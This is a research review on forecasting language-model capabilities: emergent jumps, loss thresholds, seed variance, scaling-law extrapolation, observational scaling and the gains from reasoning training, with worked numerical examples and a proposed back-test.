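Induction heads affect the prediction of so much text that the average loss visibly changes when they form. Most new abilities would have far too small an effect on the average to notice. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model of scaling in 2023. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, a network learns separate units of ability, each perhaps suddenly, but total loss still falls smoothly because predicting text requires some units much more often than others.

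For a simple illustration, suppose that a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens requires unit number k. Half of all tokens then require the first unit, a sixth the second and a twelfth the third. Suppose too that the network learns the units in that order, and that lacking the required unit adds 1 to its penalty on a token. After it has learned n units, the part of its loss above the minimum is

1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) + 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) + … = 1/(n + 1)

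The loss is 0.1 after 9 units and 0.01 after 99, following a smooth scaling law. Learning the hundredth unit lowers the loss only from 0.0100 to 0.0099, but the model goes from complete failure to complete success on a test of only that unit. Scores on a test that draws on hundreds of units would rise gradually.

Real pretraining provides some evidence for this picture. Barez and colleagues describe a study that tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at points that recurred from run to run. An earlier run could therefore help predict sudden changes in a later one of the same kind. The model also implies that rarer units are learned later, but forecasting a particular ability this way requires knowing which units it depends on and how often text requires them.

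The quantization model gives no reason to expect more jumps from reasoning than from recalling facts. A unit can just as well be a single fact, and scores jump on tests that depend on very few units.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used much larger models and compared tasks directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular intervals. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K's math word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than chance until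 their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually.

When Du and colleagues rescored the two exams, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which here sums the squared errors over all four options, improved earlier. But before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving each option 25%. The models had learned to spread probability more evenly across the options but still couldn't identify the right one.

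This is fairly good evidence of a real threshold, because the training text and design stayed the same and the curves for three models bent at the same loss. But the scores didn't jump after the bend. Du and colleagues also rescored only the exams. For GSM8K, the clearest test of reasoning among the 12, the evidence for a threshold comes from exact match, the metric most likely to create one.

The exam scores showed no sign of the jump until the loss had fallen to the threshold. Twenty-eight smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. Once the threshold is known, a scaling law can help predict when another model trained on the same text will reach it. If the scaling law given earlier has an α of 0.05 and the lowest possible loss is 1.7, a model at 2.3 needs 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the computation to reach the threshold of 2.2,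 because the part of its loss above the minimum has to fall from 0.6 to 0.5. That threshold doesn't apply to models trained on other text or models that divide text into tokens differently, and Du and colleagues caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

### Skills whose parts multiply

An ability can also emerge late because it needs several others at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, which was either red or blue and either large or small. They trained the models on some of the eight combinations and tested them on the others. For example, a model might be asked for a small blue triangle after seeing small circles, blue circles and triangles, but never all three features together.

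The models learned combinations that differed from the training images in one feature before those that differed in two. Success on new combinations came suddenly, even though it was measured continuously, as the product of the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right. If a model gets the shape and colour right with a probability of 0.95 each but guesses the size, with a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.45. When the probability for size also reaches 0.95, the product is 0.86, so the whole improvement seems to happen while the slowest skill improves.

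Okawa and colleagues chose to measure success as the product of the accuracies on three skills, so it compounds in the same way that makes exact match steep on long problems. That doesn't make the jump an illusion, because an image with one wrong feature isn't the image that someone asked for. Measuring the three skills separately gives testers a good warning sign, because it shows which skill is holding the combination back and how fast that skill is improving.

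Features that were rarer in the training images took considerably more training to combine. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying any of these results directly to large models. They compare their experiments to studies of fruit flies or mice, which suggest hypotheses about humans but don't settle them.

### Runs that split into successes and failures

Most scaling results come from one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of different seeds at each size, with the same data and settings. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that added the 40-digit numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

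As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Single runs can therefore mislead. Suppose that 10%, 50% and 90% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, and that successful runs score 90% and failed ones zero. The average scores are then 9%, 45% and 81%. But a developer who trains one network per size has about a 40% chance of seeing 0, 0 and 90, which looks like a sudden jump at the third size, and about a 40% chance of seeing 0, 90 and 90, which looks like one at the second.

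Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had caused the split. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each sum and averaged it over the sums, and the runs still formed two groups. This is the best control in any of these studies, because the runs differ only in seed and there are enough of them to show the whole distribution.

Zhao and colleagues have weaker evidence on language models. They reset the final layers of two Qwen models 80 times each and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, rather than pretraining from scratch. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. The runs also split when measured by loss. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about the level of guessing or higher. But the runs near 0% had failed to answer in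 the multiple-choice format, so we can't infer much about knowledge or reasoning from the split. Zhao and colleagues think that learning this format drives sudden gains on MMLU in general. It could explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found, though scores on a reading test with a similar format improved smoothly in Du's experiments.

The random seed may matter less for large models. Barez and colleagues cite research in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, though a few runs differed substantially.

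A rare success in a small model is the warning sign for this kind of jump. In the addition experiments, some runs succeeded once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, a developer who trains 50 networks of that size has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. Training 50 small networks is affordable, and it can show whether the ability is within reach at all, which a single run can't.

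### Two recent claims of phase transitions

Many papers now describe abrupt changes in neural networks as phase transitions, the physics term for an abrupt change of state such as ice melting. Two recent examples have much weaker controls than the work above.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They counted the correct and incorrect words in its output, fitted statistical distributions to the counts, and found a distinct turning point early in training. They report that this turning point isn't apparent in the loss. This is what we would expect if the metric creates the jump, because a string of letters either is a word or isn't. The result comes from one small model trained on one collection of text. Accuracy on single letters might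 give early warning of the jump, since it can improve steadily before whole words appear.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) studies reasoning itself, using the internal activity of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they wrote more than 25,000 chains of thought. One measure is the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in that activity. For legal reasoning, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which Anderson interprets as a phase transition. It barely changed for science (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both models.

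Two models can't show whether a change is abrupt, since a gradual decline would also pass through both points. Without models in between, we also can't tell whether there was a warning sign. The models come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size may not be the cause. The value 501 appears in three of the six measurements, which suggests that the method may have reached a ceiling. The measure also describes how a model's internal activity is arranged, which can change without any change in ability. If we set these problems aside, the result would count slightly against the idea that mathematical reasoning reorganises suddenly with scale.

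### Reasoning, recall and the step to large models

Abrupt jumps also appear outside reasoning tasks. Modular arithmetic and long addition count as reasoning here, since the network has to derive answers it never saw. Drawing a new combination of features is at most distantly related to reasoning. Induction heads copy from the prompt, which is neither recall nor much of a derivation, though any model that works from supplied documents needs something like it. The best evidence for a threshold under continuous metrics comes from exams that depend a good deal on knowledge.

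Du and colleagues' benchmarks come closest to a direct comparison of recall and reasoning. Accuracy on TriviaQA, factual questions that the models answered from memory, had a correlation of −0.994 with loss. For the reasoning benchmark GSM8K, the correlation was −0.874. That fits the view that reasoning is harder to predict, but some of the difference may come from exact-match scoring, which can make accuracy rise more steeply. Measuring the same models' pass rates over thousands of attempts per problem would show how much of the difference remains.

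Recall can also improve suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a network's knowledge of facts stopped improving while the network formed the attention circuits it needed to retrieve them, and then improved rapidly.

Scale is the other obstacle to applying these results. The clearest accounts of how a jump happens come from networks with a few million parameters or fewer. The largest models with a threshold under a continuous metric had 32 billion parameters, and the largest models today have a trillion or more. None of the experiments included reasoning training. Experiments on small networks can show that smooth training sometimes produces an abrupt ability and suggest what to look for, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often this happens in large models or how big the jumps are.

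It is also unclear how useful the internal warning signs are. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all of this work, researchers found the warning sign after training had finished and then traced it back through saved copies of the network. A network has thousands of internal quantities, so some will have changed by chance before any given jump. In a convincing test, researchers would name the quantity and the expected jump in advance, and count false alarms as well as successes.

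## Predicting scores from smaller models and from other tasks

Most forecasters can't examine a network's internals, but they have test scores. A developer can measure small models and extrapolate to a large one before paying to train it. Anyone can use a finished model's scores on some tests to estimate its score on another. Researchers have tried both methods on real models and measured the errors, although few set out to compare recall with reasoning.

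### From computation to loss to score

Benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate directly. When Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to go straight from a model's size and training data to its accuracy, their predictions missed by more than 30 points on average. They did far better in two steps. The first step predicts the task loss, which is the penalty for the text of the correct answer, averaged over its length:

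task loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other constants come from small models. The second step turns the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k·(loss − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model achieves half that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

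For brevity, this invented example uses the simpler scaling law, in which loss depends only on computation. Three small models take a test with four options per question, and the developer wants to predict the score of a model with 100 times the computation of the largest.

| Training computation (operations) | Task loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.300 | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 1.140 | 31% |
| 10²² | 1.012 | 43% |
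| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.828 | 75% |

The three losses fit a curve with a floor of 0.5, and the part above the floor shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computation. After two more tenfold increases, the predicted loss is 0.828. With b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.9, the second curve converts that loss to a predicted score of 75%. A straight line through the first and third scores would have given only about 60%.

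Small measurement errors change the forecast a lot, though. If the third model's loss had been measured as 1.020 instead of 1.012, a difference of less than 1%, the fitted floor would have been 0.66 and the forecast loss 0.863. The forecast score would then have been 69%, a change of about six points.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used their results to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models took less than 1% of the computation used for the large ones. On MMLU and three tests of common sense, the predictions were within two points of the actual scores. Over all eight tests, the average error was about four points.

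The worst predictions were for ARC Challenge, the set of science questions, where the forecasts were too low by about 17% of the actual score. Noise explains much of the difference in error between tests. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's task loss varied over its last ten saved copies, and tests with more variation tended to have larger errors. They had already excluded two tests for being too noisy, so the average error of four points is probably lower than it would be for benchmarks in general.

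MMLU, the most knowledge-heavy of the eight tests, was among the easiest to predict. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that recall rises more consistently with model size. But it doesn't compare recall with extended reasoning, because all eight tests are multiple-choice and none requires pages of working.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind did involve a reasoning task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval. OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, which is very rare for forecasts in this field.

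The formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is computation and α and k are constants. It has the same shape as the one Hu and colleagues used for PassUntil. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty for smaller models and made a prediction for each. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that four of the other five did almost as well. The exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

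This is evidence that scores on a reasoning task can be predicted over a very long extrapolation. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method works only if every small model solves a problem at least occasionally. A forecaster worried about new abilities would most want to know about those problems. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's size or training computation, so nobody outside the company could check the fit. And GPT-4 predates reasoning training, which has since changed how models do on this sort of task.

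The report gives one example of a misleading trend. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find things that larger models do worse, had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

Other researchers haven't been able to extrapolate as far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models to predict the pass rate of Pythia-12B, an open model. The forecasts were useful only when the largest of the smaller models used at least about a hundredth as much computation as Pythia-12B. Even then, the error in −ln(pass rate) levelled off at about 10%. An error of that size puts the forecast at 47% or 54% when the true pass rate is 50%, which is fine for most purposes, but at 0.6% or 1.6% when the true rate is 1%.

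Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated about as far, to models that took roughly 80 and 200 times the computation of their largest small model. A hundredfold extrapolation is useful because it would cover nearly three years of growth if the computation behind the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year. But developers rarely keep the same training recipe for three years, and the fitted constants are specific to the recipe.

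### How often the curves fail

All these successes come from tasks that somebody chose, so it is hard to tell how typical they are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple curve linking loss to score. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

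The 39% figure applies to only one family of curves. Tasks that stayed flat and then rose count as failures, although an S-shaped curve like Bhagia and colleagues' describes them better. Such a curve is still hard to extrapolate if all the small models fall on its flat part. So 39% is probably too pessimistic for someone who picks the right curve, but two-step forecasts on hand-picked tasks make the method look better than it is.

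Results on the same task can also differ between projects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in another. The two projects used different model designs and numbers of answer options. The text used to measure loss also matters. For one reading test, measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web pages reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

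Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by the shape of their curves, not by whether they needed recall or reasoning, so their result can't show which kind of task departs from its curve more often. It does give a base rate for how often tasks in general do so. Without evidence that a benchmark has followed its curve before, a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will.

### Forecasting before a model can solve anything

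Another problem with hard reasoning tests is that small models all score about zero. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get around this by giving the model someone else's solution. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem may still assign a high probability to the next step of a good solution when given the earlier steps.

Patel and colleagues ran a worked solution through the model and recorded, at each token, measures such as how uncertain the model was and whether the solution's actual token was among its top five guesses. The model never had to write an answer. Ten measures, each averaged with eight different weightings, gave 80 numbers per model and task. They used four benchmarks to learn how to combine these numbers, then used the combination to rank 18 models on two other benchmarks.

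The table compares the rankings with the models' real order. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Ranking by loss on web text | Ranking by the combined measures |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (professional and academic knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 0.25 | 0.78 |
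| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Both methods predict the ranking of models better on the two benchmarks that depend most on knowledge than on competition mathematics and programming. This is one of the few direct comparisons available, and it favours the view that reasoning is harder to predict. It isn't strong evidence, because AIME has only 30 problems a year, so luck affects the actual ranking more. The differences between benchmarks are also not much larger than the variation from one selection of models to another.

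A ranking doesn't predict a model's score, either. Patel and colleagues followed a single 7-billion-parameter model through pretraining and used its early scores to predict its final ones, 18 times further into training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computation. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided very large errors. All ten were non-reasoning tests. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, they extrapolated only their own measures, not the scores, so it is still unknown whether the method can predict reasoning scores, which matter most here.

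Small models have to be well trained before they can be used to predict the scores of larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for scaling laws in models with between 4 and 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

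Even then, fits to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor, E, varied widely. The invented example above has the same weakness. These experiments also predict loss, not task scores. Converting loss to scores relies on the link that Du and colleagues found, which holds only for models trained on the same text. A developer who adds reasoning training changes much more than the text, so forecasting those gains requires separate methods.

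### Whether the same computation keeps buying the same score

Forecasters who can't train a series of small models can use the scores of other people's models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of models, most of them open. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation fall below. They preferred this to the best score, which can come from a single outlier. For example, one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best version scored 8%.

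They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods ending in March 2025. If nothing had changed, about 2% of the newer models would have beaten the old boundary. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that figure. The main exception was mathematics, where more new models beat the boundary than expected, especially in the earliest comparison. The boundary also shifted on an instruction-following test, but by less.

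So the boundary for mathematics was less stable than the others. The difference is much larger over the whole collection, which runs to March 2026. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of a given size usually train on more text, so part of each increase probably reflects extra computation. A 2024 forecast of what a 13-billion-parameter model could ever do in mathematics would have been badly wrong.

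This is the most relevant result so far for models that reason better than they recall, and it partly supports the worry that they are harder to predict. But two of the four stable benchmarks, BBH and MuSR, also depend heavily on reasoning. If reasoning in general were harder to predict, their boundaries should have moved too. The better explanation is that developers worked hard on mathematics after pretraining. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics, so mathematics scores depend mostly on what happens after pretraining, while the forecast uses pretraining compute as its input.

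Scores can still be predictable when the boundary is unstable. If the boundary moves up at a steady rate, a forecaster can add a time trend. A forecast that uses only pretraining computation as its input fails.

The researchers also checked whether models had seen the test questions, by comparing scores on AIME 2025 with scores on an older mathematics test for models released before and after the 2025 competition. The later models did slightly better on AIME 2025 than their scores on the older test would suggest. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though a modest effect remains possible. A larger limitation is that the researchers checked each boundary only at levels of computation that earlier models had already reached, so their results show how well a forecast carries over to newer models but not to bigger ones.

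### One general ability and a second for reasoning

The other way to forecast a model's score on a task is to use its scores on different tasks. Whether this works depends on how strongly the scores correlate, which the earlier formula with g and ρ left open. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, answered this question for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

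The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second, which the researchers call reasoning, put most weight on mathematics and code. Together with a third component for programming, they accounted for about 97%. The researchers cite two earlier analyses with similar results, one in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation and another in which three factors explained 82%.

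If all eight tests were equally correlated and on a common scale, a first component that explains 80% of the variance would mean a correlation (ρ) of about 0.77 between any two tests. Knowing a model's general ability would then roughly halve the error in forecasting its score on a test, compared with guessing the average. That supports the view that general ability makes models easier to predict.

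It's less helpful here because the question is about models of similar overall strength. A collection that includes very weak and very strong models will have a large general component almost automatically, because the strong ones do better at everything. Among models of similar strength, the general component hardly varies, so most of the differences come from the smaller components, including the one for reasoning.

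Observational scaling laws use the components to make forecasts. In simplified form, with S for a model's components and C for its training computation, they are

log-odds of the score = β·S + α

S = θ·ln C + ν

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants β and α are set by the task and are the same for every model. Only θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability than others from the same amount of computation. A forecaster can therefore combine data on models from many developers without training any.

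Suppose a model's log-odds of answering correctly are g + 1.5r on a mathematics test and g − r on a trivia test, where g is general ability and r is the reasoning component. A model with g = 0 and r = 1 should score 82% in mathematics and 27% in trivia. A forecaster who knows only g would predict 50% for both, which is 32 points too low for mathematics and 23 points too high for trivia. A forecaster who also knows r would get both scores right. A large gap between reasoning and recall is therefore a problem for forecasts that treat ability as a single number, but not necessarily for forecasts that use two.

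Ruan and colleagues report that they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps. They also report that some supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve that they could fit using small models. These results are promising, but they date from 2024, before reasoning training became standard.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on newer models and again found that three components explained about 95% of the variation. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining computation. If the others include something like the reasoning component, computation can help predict how strong a model will be overall but is little help in predicting how its reasoning will compare with its recall. A forecaster would have to measure that balance on the finished model or know how the developer plans to train it.

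### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a method for predicting how a model will do on a particular question, which can't be seen from its average benchmark score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rate each question on 18 scales, including several kinds of knowledge and reasoning, and use a model's successes and failures to estimate how high a level it can handle on each scale.

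For example, suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 but knowledge only up to level 2. It should solve a level 4 logic puzzle that needs almost no knowledge, but fail a simple question about an obscure treaty that needs level 4 knowledge. An average score on a benchmark that mixed the two kinds of question would predict the same chance of success on both. Across 15 models, the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learn directly from the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. They are the most natural tool for a model with a large gap between reasoning and knowledge, because they rate each question's demands on the two separately.

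This kind of forecast relies on models failing more often on harder questions, and an earlier study gives reason to be cautious about that. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' mistakes with how difficult people find the questions, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Models did fail more often on harder questions. But people could not rely on the answers even to the easiest questions, and larger models trained to follow instructions gave wrong answers where earlier ones had often avoided answering. The problem affected both knowledge and reasoning tasks. A forecast of 95% accuracy on easy questions may therefore be correct without showing which 5% of the answers will be wrong.

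### A back-test to run on public data

None of these studies compares forecast errors for models with large and small reasoning-recall gaps at the same overall strength. Much of the data for this comparison is public, since Zhang and colleagues released the scores of more than 2,000 models they had tested, in addition to those already on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Researchers could use only the scores available before a past date to forecast the scores of later models, then compare the errors for the two groups.

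1. List each model's release date, parameters, training tokens and scores. Estimate pretraining computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Group models that share a base model, because there are hundreds of variants of a few popular ones (197 of Llama 3 8B in the first three months of 2025 alone), and they aren't independent evidence.

2. Label the benchmarks before looking at any errors. MMLU-Pro can stand for knowledge, and MATH, BBH and MuSR for reasoning. GPQA is disputed, so report it separately. MMLU-Pro isn't pure recall, so add a set of short factual questions if you can run the models yourself.

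3. Choose a cut-off date, such as the end of 2024, and fit only on models released before it. Make one forecast from computation, with an S-shaped curve, and another from the model's scores on the other benchmarks. As a baseline, also predict that each new model will match the average older model of its size.

4. Record every error in log-odds as well as in percentage points. A rise from 50% to 55% and one from 94% to 99% are both five points, but in log-odds the second is about nine times as large.

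5. For each kind of task, calculate the average error and the spread around it separately. If the forecasts for mathematics are all about 12 points too low, they lack a time trend, and adding one may fix them. If they average out to zero but miss by 12 points in both directions, the scores really are harder to predict.

6. Pair each model that has a large gap with one of similar overall strength that has a small gap, and compare their errors. Calculate the gap from different benchmarks than the ones you forecast. Otherwise a model that does surprisingly well in mathematics will get a larger gap and a larger error from the same score, and the two will seem related even if they aren't.

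The whole procedure is worth repeating with several cut-off dates. Mathematics drifted most in the earliest of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, so a single date could make it look either much less predictable than everything else or barely different. Leaving the largest older models out of the fit would test extrapolation to bigger models as well as newer ones.

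## Predicting what reasoning training and longer thinking will add

Pretraining computation was a poor guide to mathematics scores because much of the progress in mathematics came after pretraining. Forecasting how well a strong reasoner will perform therefore requires predicting how much reasoning training will add and how much the model will gain from thinking longer. Research on both is much newer than research on pretraining.

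### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reasoning training compares a model's attempts at the same problem, often in groups of 16. Each attempt gets a mark of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training algorithm calculates

advantage = mark − average mark in the group

It then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. If two of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, no attempt differs from the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the parameters.

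How often a hard problem affects training therefore depends on how often the model already solves it. With a pass rate of 5%, 56% of groups contain at least one success. With a pass rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% do, and at one in a million, the first success takes about 62,500 groups on average. The model can fail such a problem for most of a training run and then improve quickly, since each success makes the next more likely. Practice on related problems can also raise the pass rate.

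### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to study how scores rise during this stage. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reasoning training, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score that training would approach if it went on forever. M is the computation needed to produce half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 65%, M is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.7. The score is then 45% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000, 64.2% after 50,000 and 64.8% after 100,000.

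The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. For example, computing the network's final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Increasing the limit on tokens per attempt from 14,000 to about 32,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress.

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. They continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the score levelled off near 65%. The kind of curve used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, predicted a ceiling of 100%.

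This is good evidence for the S shape, but the forecast covered only a doubling of computation late in training. In the invented example, that doubling adds about half a point, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. In a harder test with a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the model's scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

Both tests used problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used few problems per training step, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so a developer watching only the fitted curve would have missed this. The method also needs a stable training recipe, and the one Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

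Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the curves on outside benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, then extended both runs to nearly twice the computation used for fitting. The forecasts were reliable in mathematics but much less so in coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of computation) fitted the early scores almost equally well. With further training, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line and the run that included code levelled off, so the early scores weren't enough to tell how near the ceiling was.

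Forecasting is also difficult because developers have increased reasoning training unusually fast. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for it on its reasoning model o3 as on the earlier o1, and that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much for R1-Zero's reasoning training as for its pretraining. From 3.75%, a 27-fold increase would make the two stages equal. After that, reasoning training can't grow much faster than the whole budget. A trend in scores that begins in 2024 therefore includes some one-time gains from this catching up.

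### New abilities or rare successes made common

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second view. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every benchmark.

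For example, on a hypothetical test with 100 problems, a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt before training. After training, it has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The original model overtakes the trained one at 46 attempts. Training made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can ever solve.

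With hundreds of attempts, some right answers will be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 problems from a school mathematics set that it usually failed, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. They also claim that the original models could already produce all of the trained models' solutions, but they directly checked how likely the original model was to produce those solutions on only two problems.

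Other results favour the first view. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 2025 project called ProRL trained a small model on mixed reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised a Qwen model's pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task it had rarely solved before. On mathematics benchmarks, though, they mostly saw the pattern Yue and colleagues describe.

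Some of the evidence for new strategies is weaker than it sounds. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to play chess and found that reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. It counted any move with a probability below 5% as nearly absent, but a move with a probability of 4% has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A forecaster who took enough samples before the reinforcement learning would have found many of these moves.

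In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest that the order of training stages explains the disagreement. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to saved copies, either directly or after fine-tuning on worked solutions. On school mathematics problems, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning, rather than the reinforcement learning, narrows what a model can do.

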